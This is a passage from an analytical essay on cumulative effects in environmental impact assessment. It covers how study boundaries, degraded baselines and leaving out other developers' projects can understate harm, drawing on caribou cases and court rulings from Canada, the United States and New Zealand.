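The Nunavut board has since shown that it can refuse to accept weak evidence. In 2023, it advised against Agnico Eagle's plan to extend its Meliadine gold mine, citing "considerable uncertainty in relation to the scale and scope of effects", according to Radio Canada International's *Nunavut review board says Rankin Inlet mine expansion should not go forward* (2023). The board did this despite local support for the mine's economic benefits. It also invited the company to reapply, since further monitoring might give a clearer picture of the caribou nearby.

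### How much freedom does the company have?

A company accused of choosing a convenient boundary can fairly reply that no boundary is neutral. João likewise writes that the choice of scale is not politically neutral, because different interests prefer different scales. She also writes that different issues need different boundaries, so a company that uses six study areas in one statement may be right to do so.

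The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency gives the example of a project that takes only a small part of a region's deer habitat. If an Indigenous community hunts in that part, the hunters could lose a great deal even though the deer population stays healthy. The whole region is therefore a sensible study area for assessing effects on the deer, but a poor one for assessing effects on hunting.

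The herd's range was also a sensible study area for the caribou in the first example, and the 0.6% figure was correct. The company would need to add the share of that range that all activities together affect.

Official guidance narrows the choice. The agency generally recommends basing the study area on where the valued component lives and how far the project's effects reach. It advises against drawing it around a cluster of projects, because that can miss other pressures on the animals. It wants the time span to cover the project's whole life and any effects that appear late. The company must explain each boundary in writing and be ready to change it if new information requires it. The agency can also give directions for a particular project.

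But the agency doesn't specify when a boundary is too large. It allows "any other option" for either kind of boundary if the company fully justifies it, and it recommends, but does not require, consulting its staff first. The document is for information only, and the law overrides it where the two conflict.

Rules about study areas probably prevent the crudest choices but leave a good deal of room among the rest, depending on the data. If biologists have mapped a herd's range well, a company would struggle to defend a circle of 10 kilometres around its mine as its study area. In Kaska territory, Cameron and Doyle report that habitat data are missing or more than 25 years old for eight of the eleven herds, so an assessor has no reliable range to use for those herds. The rules also do little to prevent project splitting, because the company draws its boundaries around whatever project it has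 submitted.

It is harder to say how often companies use this freedom to their own advantage. The Yukon and Nunavut studies document the results of particular boundaries, but neither compares a company's choices with those a disinterested ecologist would have made for the same projects. Without that comparison, self-interest, bad luck, small budgets and poor surveys are all plausible explanations for many of the cases.

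A company may have the most choice when it decides how far back to look. The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency lists several acceptable starting points, such as the first recorded effect on the animals, a change in land use, or an earlier time when the animals were less disturbed. If the old records are poor, the company may start later.

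## What happens when the starting point is already degraded?

The present is the easiest starting point. A company can send biologists to count today's caribou, but it may have only a few old surveys and hunters' memories of the herd from fifty years ago. The present valley, damaged or not, is also the one the project will change.

However, present conditions already include the harm from every earlier project. In the copper company's valley, the caribou herd has already shrunk from 1,000 animals to 400. If the company takes 400 as its baseline, nobody has to count the 600 missing animals as an effect of anything. The company predicts that its mine will reduce the herd by 8 animals, or 2%. If the government approves the mine and the prediction is right, the next company will use 392 as its baseline.

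### Twenty projects at 4% each

Suppose twenty companies apply, one after another, to build in the same forest. Each project removes 4% of the remaining caribou habitat, and the authorities treat any loss above 5% as significant. Each company honestly measures its impact against the conditions it finds and reports a 4% loss, so the authorities approve all twenty projects.

Each project leaves 96% of the habitat present when it starts. After twenty projects, the forest has 44% of its original habitat (0.96^20).

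| Project | Loss the company reports | Same loss as a share of the original habitat | Original habitat left | Total loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1st | 4% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| 5th | 4% | 3.4% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| 10th | 4% | 2.8% | 66.5% | 33.5% |
| 11th | 4% | 2.7% | 63.8% | 36.2% |
| 20th | 4% | 1.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% |

If the authorities had set a limit of 35% on the total loss since the forest was intact, the eleventh project would have been the first to break it.

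Adding up the losses in the twenty reports gives 80%, which is too high because each company took its 4% from a smaller forest than the one before. To find the real loss of 56%, somebody needs either all twenty reports, to multiply together the fractions of forest each company left, or a record of how much habitat there was at the start.

The limit has to apply to the total loss from all projects. Making every company measure its own loss as a share of the original forest would not solve the problem, because the twentieth project takes only 1.8% of the original habitat and would look even less significant than it does now.

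A present-day baseline can sometimes give an earlier warning. Suppose each project instead destroys 4 square kilometres of a forest that began with 100. The seventh company finds only 76 square kilometres left and has to report a loss of 5.3%, which is significant. Measured against the original forest, every project's loss would be 4%, including the 25th, which would destroy the last of it.

Which version is more realistic depends on where companies build. If a mine covers 4% of a region and its owner picks the site for the ore, without regard to caribou, it will on average destroy about 4% of whatever habitat is left, because earlier projects have already ruined part of the site. A mine of the same size therefore destroys less habitat in a damaged forest than in an intact one, and the company's report looks no worse than the first company's did. (An AI developer that compares its new model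 with the riskiest models already available also has a baseline that moves with each release.)

### Land too damaged to matter

Earlier damage can also become an argument for allowing more. Collard, Dempsey and Holmberg (2020), in *Extirpation despite regulation?*, read 65 Canadian environmental assessments of projects that might have seriously harmed caribou. In 12, the assessors predicted insignificant effects partly because caribou no longer used the area or because the land was already degraded.

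One of the 12 concerned the Lower Mattagami hydroelectric complex in Ontario, assessed from 2007 to 2010. The plan, now complete, was to build new and larger generating stations along the river, and the work might have disturbed caribou in their breeding and wintering ranges. The assessment concluded that the area "does not contain prime woodland caribou habitat because it has been heavily disturbed". Its reasons included nearby roads and structures, and extensive logging next to Smoky Falls, where one of the existing stations stands. The older hydroelectric works were presumably part of the disturbance that made the new ones look harmless.

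The description of the land may well have been accurate. Caribou keep away from roads and clearings, so a new station beside an old one probably does them less harm than the same station in untouched forest. If a company has to build somewhere, damaged land is often the better choice.

Damaged land can recover. The old forest that woodland caribou depend on grows back slowly, and Collard and colleagues argue that each new project makes the animals' return less likely or at least delays it. They found assessors seemed to give this little thought, even though recovery is an explicit goal of Canada's federal law on species at risk. A company that counts only the habitat its project will destroy today can leave out habitat that would otherwise have grown back.

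The argument also lets developers dismiss the loss of the last of a habitat. The area around the Brule coal mine in British Columbia had little good caribou habitat left. The mine's 2005 assessment predicted that noise and other disturbance would eliminate 100% of the area's "moderately high suitability" habitat, yet it rated the effects on caribou as insignificant or minimal.

In some of the 12 cases, Indigenous communities disputed the facts. The Hatchet Lake Denesuline First Nation rejected the claim that there were no caribou around the proposed Tazi Twé hydroelectric project. At Midwest, a proposed uranium mine in northern Saskatchewan, the Athabasca Denesuline objected that the claim that caribou were absent was based only on an aerial survey. Local elders said the site was critical caribou habitat.

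The company behind the Joslyn North mine in northern Alberta did not assess effects on caribou, on the grounds that the area had no suitable habitat and nobody had sighted any caribou there. The community of Fort McKay and a local Métis organisation asked for more study because traditional knowledge showed that caribou did use the area, but they eventually supported the mine.

Collard and colleagues don't report independent counts that would settle who was right. Still, woodland caribou live at low densities across large forests, so an aerial survey could easily miss them. Cameron and Doyle checked similar claims in the Yukon against range maps and found most of them wrong. The communities' testimony therefore deserves more weight than it would if we had only the two conflicting accounts.

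Three Indigenous groups raised a different objection to the Kami ore project. They worried that it would hinder efforts to restore the caribou herds and destroy land to which caribou might return. This objection holds even if the surveys were right and no caribou lived there at the time.

It is hard to say how much the argument changed the results. It was only part of the reasoning in all 12 assessments, and the assessors might have found the effects insignificant without it. On the other hand, Collard and colleagues left out assessments that mentioned caribou without discussing possible effects on them, so their sample may be missing some companies that dismissed the animals early.

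### Should past losses count?

Duinker and Greig, the critics who devised the mine-and-mill example, think an assessment should not dwell on past losses. They define a project's impact as the difference between the future with the project and the future without it, both starting from the present. Earlier projects have already done their harm, and nobody can undo it. In their view, the past matters only because assessors can learn from it how a valued component responds to pressure, which helps them make better predictions.

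This definition works against the reasoning at Lower Mattagami, because the future without the project may differ from the present. Suppose the old logging roads in the copper company's valley are growing over. Without the new mine, the herd would recover from 400 to 600 over thirty years. With the mine, it would reach only 450, so the impact is 150 animals. If the company instead compared the future with today's count, it could truthfully say that the herd will grow by 50 even if the mine goes ahead.

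Comparing the future with the mine to the future without it can also help the company. If today's herd of 400 is going to fall to 200 without the mine and to 190 with it, the mine is responsible for the loss of 10 animals. Comparing the 190 with today's herd would wrongly attribute a loss of 210 to the mine.

So assessors can define a project's own contribution without referring to the past, provided that they forecast recovery honestly. Judging whether the total harm is acceptable is much harder without the past. Duinker and Greig themselves want the combined stress on a valued component to stay within tolerable limits, and such limits are often based on an earlier state.

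Suppose a stream originally carries 100 units of water, and companies can safely remove up to 70% of that flow. After a mine takes 40 units, a mill that plans to take 35 may measure its share against the 60 that remain. Its share is then only 58%, which looks safely below the limit, but together the mine and mill take 75% of the original flow and the fish die. To catch this, the assessment needs a record of the original flow.

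When nobody knows the limit, history may be the best available guide. A record of 1,000 caribou doesn't prove that 400 is too few, but it shows that the valley once supported more. Collard and colleagues want assessors to look back for a similar reason. They argue that assessors can classify caribou as absent only by ignoring the time before industry displaced them, and that this neglect then removes the chance of recovery.

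An obvious objection is that no year is a natural starting point. Tyack, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Managing the effects of multiple stressors on wildlife populations in their ecosystems*, point out that people have altered most ecosystems in many ways and for a very long time. A developer proposing one project would struggle to account for centuries of fishing, pollution, construction and climate change. And if the developer may choose the "original" year, it can pick one in which the herd happened to be small.

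For some years, official advice in the United States took a middle position. *Guidance on the Consideration of Past Actions in Cumulative Effects Analysis* (Connaughton, 2005), a memorandum to federal agencies from the chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, described the required analysis as "forward-looking" and called for a review of past actions only as far as this would inform the decision. Agencies could generally just look at "the current aggregate effects of past actions", without examining each one's history. They could also use experience with similar projects to predict the effects of a new one, much as Duinker and Greig recommend. The Council has since withdrawn the memorandum.

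This spares agencies a good deal of archival work. The copper company wouldn't need to work out how many caribou the herd had lost to each of the older mines. But an effect is a difference between two states, so the company would still need some earlier state for comparison, and Connaughton did not specify one. If an assessment gives the herd's size as 400, readers can't tell how past actions changed the herd unless it also gives the earlier figure of 1,000 or some other reference point.

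### Eleven caribou in British Columbia

In *West Moberly First Nations v. British Columbia (Chief Inspector of Mines)* (2011), three judges of the British Columbia Court of Appeal had to decide how much earlier harm a government must consider. The West Moberly First Nations have a treaty right to hunt in the northeast of the province. Caribou numbers there fell sharply after the Bennett Dam was built, and the community believes that the dam's reservoir cut off the animals' migration routes. West Moberly elders have banned their people from hunting caribou since about the 1970s. The local Burnt Pine herd was down to an estimated 11 animals.

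In September 2009, provincial officials allowed First Coal Corporation to drill 173 exploration holes and dig up a 50,000-tonne sample of coal in the herd's core habitat. The mining ministry had written that a full assessment of cumulative impacts was "beyond the scope of the review". It added that the project had a small footprint compared with other activities and might affect 0.69% of the caribou in West Moberly territory.

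The ministry got this figure by dividing the herd's 11 animals by the roughly 1,599 caribou in the whole territory. Calculated this way, the effect looks smaller the closer the herd is to disappearing. If 200 animals had survived, the same project would have affected about 11% of the territory's caribou, but with 11 left, the loss of the entire herd would count as less than 1%.

In 2010 a judge ruled that the province had failed to consult the West Moberly properly, and gave it 90 days to put a plan in place to protect the herd and increase its numbers. First Coal argued on appeal that the order was an attempt to redress past wrongs, such as the dams, which had nothing to do with its permits. It relied on *Rio Tinto*, a recent case in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that past wrongs alone do not create a new duty to consult.

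Chief Justice Finch rejected the argument. In *Rio Tinto*, the new decision would have done no further harm to the river, whereas First Coal's work would harm the caribou. Finch wrote that nobody can properly judge how serious new harm might be without knowing the history. Taking the herd's condition into account simply recognised an existing state of affairs.

Justice Hinkson agreed about the context but thought the duty to repair was a separate matter. In his view, the province had to consider how to protect the remaining animals. But First Coal had sought approval only since 2005, and its project could not oblige the province to rebuild a herd that earlier events had depleted.

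Justice Garson dissented and would have upheld the permits. Garson accepted that officials could not ignore the herd's fragile state, but believed they had taken it into account. Garson also thought they were entitled to consider the larger herds nearby and the other animals that the West Moberly could hunt.

The court voted two to one to suspend the permits until the province had consulted properly, but it cancelled the order for a plan to increase the herd. The Supreme Court of Canada later refused to hear the province's appeal, according to OKT Law, a Canadian law firm.

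All three judges treated past harm as part of the context, as West Coast Environmental Law's *West Moberly Nation wins second round for the Caribou* also notes, but they disagreed about whether officials had given it enough weight. Their reasoning offers a way to resolve the dispute over past effects, because it separates the seriousness of a new loss from responsibility for old ones. The herd's history can show why losing even one more caribou would matter, without making First Coal responsible for the dams.

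The ruling is a limited precedent for company assessments because it concerns the Crown's constitutional duty to consult First Nations and does not set out what a company must put in an impact statement. According to Mondaq's *BC Court of Appeal Confines Duty to Consult to Novel Impacts*, the same court later confined consultation to the new effects of a decision in a dispute over the expansion of the Endako mine. It found no evidence of serious new effects and did not discuss how history should count when there are some, a question the commentary treats as one *West Moberly* had also left open.

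### When the total is already too high

Counting past losses creates a difficulty in places that have already crossed the limit. After the eleventh project in the invented forest, 36% of the habitat is gone, which is above the 35% limit. If anything that adds to an excessive total is significant, a hikers' hut is significant too, and the authorities have no way to distinguish it from a mine. If they judge only the addition, they are back to approving projects that take 4% at a time.

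They could make the test for additions stricter as the total rises, so that 4% is acceptable in an intact forest but not in this one. Finch used the history of the Burnt Pine herd in roughly this way. Or they could require each new project to repair at least as much habitat as it destroys. Duinker and Greig say people can still mitigate the effects of existing developments, for example by cutting pollution from plants that already operate.

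A mining company can restore an old road if the landowner agrees, but it can't make its neighbours clean up, and under Hinkson's reasoning, its project doesn't have to make up for earlier losses. That leaves the government to repair them. In the West Moberly case, the mining ministry acknowledged that the herd would need a recovery plan whether or not anyone mined there, but the province did not have one.

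## Why are other developers' projects left out?

A cumulative assessment is supposed to include mines that other companies have not built yet. The copper company can measure the pits, roads and smaller herd that old mines left behind, but future mines have had no effects to measure. The company may not know its rivals' plans, and even if it does, it can't make a rival dig a smaller pit or move a road.

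Missing knowledge alone could push a company's guess either way. The bias comes from how assessors treat the projects they are unsure about.

### Certain, foreseeable and hypothetical

The *Cumulative Effects Assessment Practitioners Guide* (Hegmann, Cocklin and colleagues, 1999), a handbook for Canadian assessors, sorts future projects by how likely they are to go ahead.

| Class | Typical signs |
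|---|---|
| Certain | The authorities have approved the project or are reviewing it, an application is imminent, or the company has officially announced it |
| Reasonably foreseeable | The project appears in an approved development plan, or may follow if the project under review goes ahead |
| Hypothetical | People have discussed the idea, but there is little more than conjecture to go on |

Hegmann and colleagues want every assessment to cover "certain" projects, and they encourage assessors to add the reasonably foreseeable ones. Even a "certain" project may not go ahead, since a company that has announced a mine may still fail to get a permit or a loan. Hegmann and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, assessments often cover only the certain projects. Their working group included consultants, regulators, academics and an Imperial Oil employee, so they knew the practice well, but they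 gave no count, and practice may have changed since they wrote in 1999.

Canadian courts have not required much more. In *The Quandary of Cumulative Effects*, a paper for judges and court practitioners, Chiasson (2012) explains that assessors need to consider only likely cumulative effects and may leave out hypothetical projects.

Even when a company knows that a neighbouring project is coming, it may have few details. According to Hegmann and colleagues, the other developer may keep its technology or production records confidential. An approved project may not yet be designed in enough detail, and a foreseeable one may be known only by name. They advise assessors to use public sources, state any assumptions and explain the uncertainty. A company can follow this advice honestly and still list projects without figures for their effects, and those projects then count as zero when the figures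 are added up.

The Cheviot case shows that reviewers can fill some of these gaps. Cardinal River Coals wanted to open the Cheviot coal mine near Jasper National Park in Alberta, and environmental groups challenged the review panel's work. In 1999, the Federal Court ruled that the panel had failed to obtain available information about logging and other mining likely to take place nearby. Chiasson explains that a panel can let the project developer collect information, but if gaps remain, the panel must obtain whatever relevant information is available, using its legal powers to demand evidence if necessary.

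The copper company has no such powers over a rival. But even a panel can only demand information that exists, and a rival that has not decided whether to build has no plans to hand over.

Regulators can also look for signs of a project before it is officially announced. The Alberta Energy and Utilities Board treated a future oil or gas project as a candidate for inclusion if a company had leased the land, begun field studies or found promising deposits. Outsiders can see some of this activity without access to confidential plans.

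### Ten projects at 30% each

Suppose ten other companies are exploring in the copper company's valley, and each has a 30% chance of opening a mine while the copper mine is operating. None has applied for a permit. Each mine will probably never be built, so the copper company calls all ten hypothetical and leaves them out.

Suppose ten other mines each have a 30% chance of opening. On average, three will open. If their chances are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one opens (1 − 0.7^10) and an 85% chance that at least two do. Should each new mine reduce the herd by 8 caribou, the copper mine's assessment omits an expected loss of 24 animals, three times the copper mine's own effect.

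The company had a reasonable argument for leaving out each mine. The total is wrong because it rounded 30% down to zero ten times.

Hegmann and colleagues suggest that a good assessment covers the most likely future, but this may not bring other developers' projects into the assessment. The most likely number of new mines is three, with a probability of 27%. However, any particular set of three mines has a probability of only 0.2%, while the probability of no new mines is 3%. A company that lists the mines by name can therefore truthfully say that the most likely list of new mines is empty.

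Assessments usually leave out more of other developers' projects the further ahead they forecast. A mine may operate for twenty years, and few companies announce their projects that far ahead. If an assessment includes only projects that are certain to go ahead, its forecast for year fifteen may include no new building by other developers.

A project can also attract activities that nobody has announced, which Hegmann and colleagues call "induced actions". People may extend the mine's road, come to hunt and fish, or open businesses to serve the workers. Most of this happens without a formal assessment. In remote areas, a company may have no other specific projects to list. If it also promises effective mitigation, it may confidently claim that there will be no cumulative effects, even though the activities its own road brings could be the only important source of them.

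A company could reply that leaving out uncertain projects does no lasting harm, because if a rival's mine goes ahead, it will need its own assessment, which will count the copper mine. Hegmann and colleagues make a related point about undeveloped areas. The first company to propose a project there has few other projects to describe, but each later company has more, so decision-makers get better information as the area fills up.

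Early decisions are hard to reverse. By the time the fourth company describes the whole valley, three mines are already operating. If the minister had known several mines were likely, the first permit might have required a different site or a road that all the mines could share.

### Describing several futures

An assessor can weight a project by its chance of going ahead instead of treating it as certain or impossible. Counting each of the ten mines at 30% of its effect adds 24 caribou to the predicted loss. This is the right average, but it can be misleading.

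Suppose all ten mines depend on a railway that the government has a 30% chance of building. Each mine still has a 30% chance of opening, but either all ten open or none does. The average is still three mines, although it's impossible for exactly three to open.

| Other mines that open | Caribou lost, including the copper mine's 8 | Chance if the mines are independent | Chance if all depend on the railway |
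|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 8 | 3% | 70% |
| One to four | 16 to 40 | 82% | 0% |
| Five to nine | 48 to 80 | 15% | 0% |
| All ten | 88 | Less than 0.001% | 30% |

If the herd could recover from a loss of at most 40 animals, the chance of exceeding that limit would be 15% with independent mines and 30% with the railway, even though the average loss of 32 would look safe.

Scenario analysis avoids this problem by describing several possible futures. For the copper mine, an assessor might write one scenario in which nobody else builds, one in which three mines open and one in which all ten do. The assessor then predicts the size of the herd in each scenario, with and without the copper mine, and reports all the results. The minister can see how much harm the mine adds in each future, and which futures would endanger the herd.

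Companies in British Columbia tried something similar in the 1990s. Westcoast Energy wanted to expand a gas plant, which would have encouraged others to drill nearby. The provincial government asked for a study of the whole gas development area, about 5,000 square kilometres, and seven companies that were active there and would use the plant supported it. Hegmann and colleagues report that the study used regional development scenarios for 1993 to 1998 instead of specific exploration and production plans. The scenarios covered existing, minimum and maximum development, measured by the number of wells and gas-drying plants and the length of roads, pipelines and seismic lines.

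Because the assessors used scenarios, they didn't need to know which company would drill which well, so nobody had to reveal a confidential plan or present an undecided plan as final. But a well's effects on caribou depend partly on its location, so the scenarios would have been less useful for protecting one particular calving ground.

Alberta's regulator also decided that early uncertainty did not justify saying nothing about future development. In its 1993 guidelines for the eastern slopes of the Rocky Mountains, it asked companies to estimate the full extent of their development from the earliest stages of exploration and to coordinate their plans with other operators where practical.

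Scenarios can still mislead if a company chooses them badly. "Maximum development" could mean two extra mines or twenty. A company might also call the worst scenario too unlikely to matter, and without probabilities a minister would have little basis for disagreeing. Even with good scenarios, somebody has to decide how much risk to the herd is acceptable.

### Permits that nobody uses

Assessors can also overstate the harm by counting every approved project as if it were certain to go ahead. North American Tungsten won approval for the Mactung mine in the Yukon but entered creditor protection in 2015 without building it. Assessors who counted Mactung as an operating mine would have included the loss of calving ground that the caribou still had.

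An assessment that counts only approved projects rounds their chance of going ahead up to 100% and rounds the chance of unannounced projects down to zero, and these errors push the total in opposite directions. For example, if a valley has four approved mines, each with a 90% chance of opening, and ten unannounced mines at 30% each, the assessment counts four mines when the expected number is 6.6. If the approved mines have only a 50% chance each, the expected number falls to five, still above the four counted. But with ten approved mines at 50% each and the same ten unannounced ones, the assessment counts ten when the expected number is eight.

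So the rule understates the total only where unannounced projects outweigh the approved ones that fail. That seems likely over decades in a region that companies are just beginning to explore. In an area with many old, unused permits, the rule could easily overstate the total.

After the earthquakes of 2010 and 2011, the region around Christchurch, New Zealand, needed gravel and stone to rebuild. A company proposed a new quarry in an area where several already operated close together, another was under construction, and others had permits but had not been developed. Taylor and Mackay (2025), in *Cumulative Effects, their Causal Pathways and Social Impact Assessment*, explain that under New Zealand case law, approved but unbuilt quarries were part of the baseline. The judge therefore had to consider the new quarry as an addition to all of the others.

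She refused permission. She accepted that the project's noise, dust, heavy traffic and changes to the landscape might each be minor if the company managed them properly. Her main concern was the cumulative effect on the area's rural character, given how many quarries the authorities had already permitted. Taylor gave evidence on social impacts in the case, so this is partly a participant's account.

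Including more quarries in the baseline could also have helped the company, because another quarry adds a smaller percentage to the dust from ten quarries than from five. The unbuilt quarries counted against this proposal because the judge considered the combined effect of all the quarries on residents. If she had looked only at the new quarry's share, the unbuilt quarries would have made the new one look less important.

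A drawback of the decision is that, if the holders of the unused permits never dig, the judge will have refused a quarry partly because of harm that never happened. An approval can therefore block a later applicant even if its holder never uses it.

New Zealand's courts have been less willing to count projects that have no permit. In an early ruling, the Court of Appeal held that cumulative effects did not include the effects of other activities that people might propose later in the same area. Under that ruling, a quarry counted as though it existed if it had a permit, but not at all if its owner had not yet proposed it. According to Taylor and Mackay, some later decisions have moved towards a broader view.

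### Responsibility without control

Now suppose the copper company has perfect information and knows that all the activities in the valley together will reduce the herd by 200 caribou, with its own mine accounting for 8 of them. It could perhaps reduce the 8 to 5 by moving its haul road. It can do nothing about the other 192, so it reports its own share, describes how it will reduce that share, and leaves the total to the government.

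There is a good case for leaving out other developers' projects. The company can't promise that its neighbours will close their roads, and making it pay for their damage would be unfair. Holding the newest company responsible for everybody's harm would also relieve the older ones of responsibility. Hegmann and colleagues accept a similar division of labour for problems that cross borders, such as global warming. They say the assessment should estimate the project's contribution and suggest ways to reduce it, so that governments can take it into account in national or international programmes. A single developer often can't fully remedy such problems.

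The objection is that everybody in the valley can say the same. If 25 projects each cost the herd 8 animals, each company can correctly report that it causes 4% of the loss and has no control over the other 96%. Together they cause all of it. (Some AI developers make a related argument in clauses about competitors, which a later section examines.)

Making the government responsible for cumulative harm would solve this problem if an agency were ready to deal with it, for example through a regional assessment. But in an ordinary project review, officials, like the developer, can't close roads on neighbouring projects.

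Another problem with the argument is that a developer controls what its own project adds, even when it can't control its neighbours. In the stream example, the mill's developer can't make the mine return any water, but it does decide whether the mill takes water that the fish still need. It can judge how serious that would be only if it counts the mine. Having no power over the neighbours is a good reason not to promise to repair their damage, but a poor reason to ignore that damage when deciding whether to add more.

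The argument is stronger in cases like the three plants, where stopping any one would change nothing. Even then, a minister who learns about all three might act against two of them.

Nelson and Shirley argue that information about other people's projects is useful partly because the public may then press the government to regulate them. In their example, the assessment of a large Australian coal mine in the habitat of an endangered finch drew attention to the failure of other laws to stop people from clearing that habitat. That was an ordinary impact assessment, and they only infer that cumulative assessments would have this effect more reliably.

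### Mexican trucks and a Utah railway

In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004, reproduced by FindLaw), the US Supreme Court considered what a government agency must study when it can't prevent a harm. Since 1982, a moratorium had kept most Mexican trucking companies from operating inside the United States, and the president intended to lift it. Congress would not let the federal truck safety agency process the companies' applications until the agency had issued new safety rules.

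The agency assessed the environmental effects of its rules but counted only minor ones, mainly from additional roadside inspections. It left out the exhaust from the Mexican trucks themselves. Opponents argued that no truck could enter until the agency issued the rules, so the rules would cause the pollution.

The Court unanimously sided with the agency. Once the president lifted the moratorium, the law required the agency to register any company willing and able to meet the safety and financial requirements, and the agency had no power to reject trucks for polluting. The Court held that an agency with no legal power to prevent an effect "cannot be considered a legally relevant 'cause' of the effect" and need not consider such effects when deciding whether a full environmental study is necessary.

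The Court also considered the federal definition of cumulative impact. Justice Thomas wrote that the definition required the agency to examine what its safety rules would add, in the context of the president's decision. The agency had done this by assuming that the trucks would come. It did not have to treat their exhaust as an effect of its own rules.

This is close to the narrower of the definition's two possible readings, which treats other people's activities only as background. It did not rule out saying a great deal about that background. But the Court also rejected the idea that an agency should prepare a full study just to inform people who have no part in its decision, which is the use Nelson and Shirley emphasise.

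FindLaw's *The Supreme Court Decision to Let Mexican Trucks Roll*, a critical commentary, argues that the agency did play a key causal role. This is clearly true in the literal sense, since the trucks could not enter without its rules. The Court considered this insufficient because the agency could not lawfully use the information to keep the trucks out. That reasoning applies less easily to a mine, because a minister may have no power over the neighbouring mines in a particular review but can still refuse the new one.

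In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court went further, ruling 8–0 for a narrower scope of review. The case concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal board that approved the railway could have refused it, but had no authority over the oil wells at one end or the refineries at the other. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that, under the ruling, an agency need not analyse the upstream or downstream effects of projects that are separate in time or place from the one it is considering, or that are outside its control. Courts reviewing an agency's analysis must also give the agency substantial deference.

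Drilling that a new railway encourages is different from an unrelated mine that affects the same herd. Still, an agency now has a stronger argument for leaving other companies' projects out of its analysis than it had in 2004.

The regulations have also changed. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* records that the Council on Environmental Quality dropped its definition of cumulative impact in 2020 and later restored it. The Council then withdrew all these regulations, effective April 2025, and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. The White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026) presents the withdrawal as a way to speed up and simplify permits.

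Federal agencies now rely mainly on their own procedures for environmental reviews, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In February 2026, the Department of the Interior, which manages large areas of public land, withdrew more than 80% of its regulations on these reviews. This removed the department's requirement to analyse cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026). Officials may still choose to study those impacts, but fewer federal rules now require companies or agencies to include them.

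Canadian courts have treated limited authority differently. Chiasson reports that once the federal assessment law of the time applied to a project, federal officials could consider cumulative effects outside federal jurisdiction and had to consider relevant matters beyond the project itself. The courts added that a cumulative effect could be significant even if the project's own effects were not.

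### A small share of bad air

California has its own environmental assessment law for state and local decisions. In *Kings County Farm Bureau v. City of Hanford* (1990), the California Court of Appeal considered a company's claim that its contribution was too small to matter.

GWF Power Systems wanted to build a coal-fired power plant beside a tyre factory in Hanford, in the San Joaquin Valley. The factory had nearly closed, which would have eliminated about 600 jobs, and the new plant was meant to cut the factory's energy costs. The city hired a consulting firm, Dames & Moore, to help prepare the environmental report. The report concluded that the plant would have no significant effect, and the city council approved it three to two.

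The valley already had too much ozone, which caused 98% of the air pollution damage to its crops. The plant would emit gases that help form ozone, but only a small amount compared with the county's other sources, so the report called the plant's contribution insignificant. According to the judges' summary, the argument was that making the air worse did not matter because it was already bad.

The report's cumulative analysis had a similar weakness. GWF was planning three plants in the area, which together would produce less than 1% of the area's emissions of each main pollutant. The report acknowledged that the combined effect of energy projects across the valley might be substantial, but it still found the Hanford plant insignificant because that plant alone would add little.

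GWF defended this approach by arguing that the word "incremental" in the state's definition of cumulative impacts required a measurement of what one project adds. The judges emphasised that the definition also covers projects that are individually minor but "collectively significant". They called GWF's approach a "ratio" theory, under which "the greater the overall problem, the less significance a project has", and concluded that the report had to assess the combined effect.

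The judges also objected to the list of other projects. The report named 30 energy projects in the middle of the valley. The state air board had recommended studying the entire valley, and a letter from the attorney general's office mentioned roughly 116 power plants of this type that companies were planning there. GWF replied that nobody had shown the missing plants would make a serious difference.

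The court rejected this reply because the public could not show the missing plants' effects without the omitted data. Accepting it would have allowed an agency to protect a weak report "simply by excluding such information". The judges also noted that local air pollution agencies could have supplied information about similar projects. State rules expressly required a list of projects to include those outside the agency's control, and a court had already applied this requirement to unbuilt office towers in San Francisco that were still under review.

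A longer list of plants would not have been enough without the first part of the ruling. If all the plants were the same size, each would account for 3.3% of the emissions from 30 plants but only 0.9% of those from 116. A company that judged its plant by its share of emissions could have used the longer list to make the plant look even less important.

The Hanford and *Public Citizen* rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they interpret different laws and because Hanford could refuse the power plant, while the truck agency could not refuse the trucks. A minister deciding on a new mine is in a position more like Hanford's. *Seven County* is harder to reconcile with the Hanford ruling, because the federal board could have refused the railway but did not have to study what other companies would do if it were built.

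The California judges found that the report gave the council too little information to make an informed decision. They did not decide that the plant's pollution was significant, or say how much extra pollution would be too much in a valley with bad air. A better report could have told the council about all 116 planned plants, but the council would still have been voting on only one of them.

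## Would an independent assessor find more harm?

In Hanford, outside consultants helped prepare the report that dismissed the power plant's pollution. But the city that hired them was not neutral, because the plant would cut costs at a major local employer. The case therefore can't show whether an interest in approval caused the omission or whether anyone reviewing a single plant would have made it.

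These two explanations predict different results if the government reassigned the copper company's assessment to a biologist with no stake in the mine. If the company's estimates are low because it wants approval, the biologist should find more harm. If they are low because the rules call for assessing one mine at a time, the biologist should write much the same statement, having the same question to answer, the same old surveys and no more knowledge of the neighbours' plans.

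Both explanations could be partly right. The biologist might raise the estimate of the mine's toll from 8 caribou to 30 and still leave out the 600 the herd has already lost.

### Doing what approval requires

Duinker and Greig argue that impact assessment is meant to protect the environment but in practice serves to get projects approved. A company mainly aims to make a profit, and a public agency to provide a service such as roads or electricity. When money is tight, both generally do only what they must to get a favourable decision.

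Companies usually do very little to assess cumulative effects. An ordinary assessment is already difficult and expensive, and a company can fairly ask why it should study mines that other companies may build later, when regulators or those companies could do it. Reviewers may not push back, since they often understand cumulative effects no better than the assessors do, according to Duinker and Greig.

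A developer can understate total harm without lying. Duinker and Greig believe that many developers care about the environment and use assessments to design better projects, and that only a few treat the process as a hurdle. Their argument about motive is plausible, but it rests on career experience, so it doesn't measure how much the motive matters.

Saving effort is enough to lower an estimate of harm, because assessors tend to count whatever they haven't studied as zero. If they filled each gap with a typical value instead, a cursory study would be less accurate but not necessarily too low.

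If companies do only what they must, a stricter reviewer should get a better study from the same self-interested company. But Duinker and Greig add that regulators focus on whether the project's own impacts are acceptably small. A regulator earns nothing from the mine, so this point supports the explanation that doesn't depend on self-interest.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

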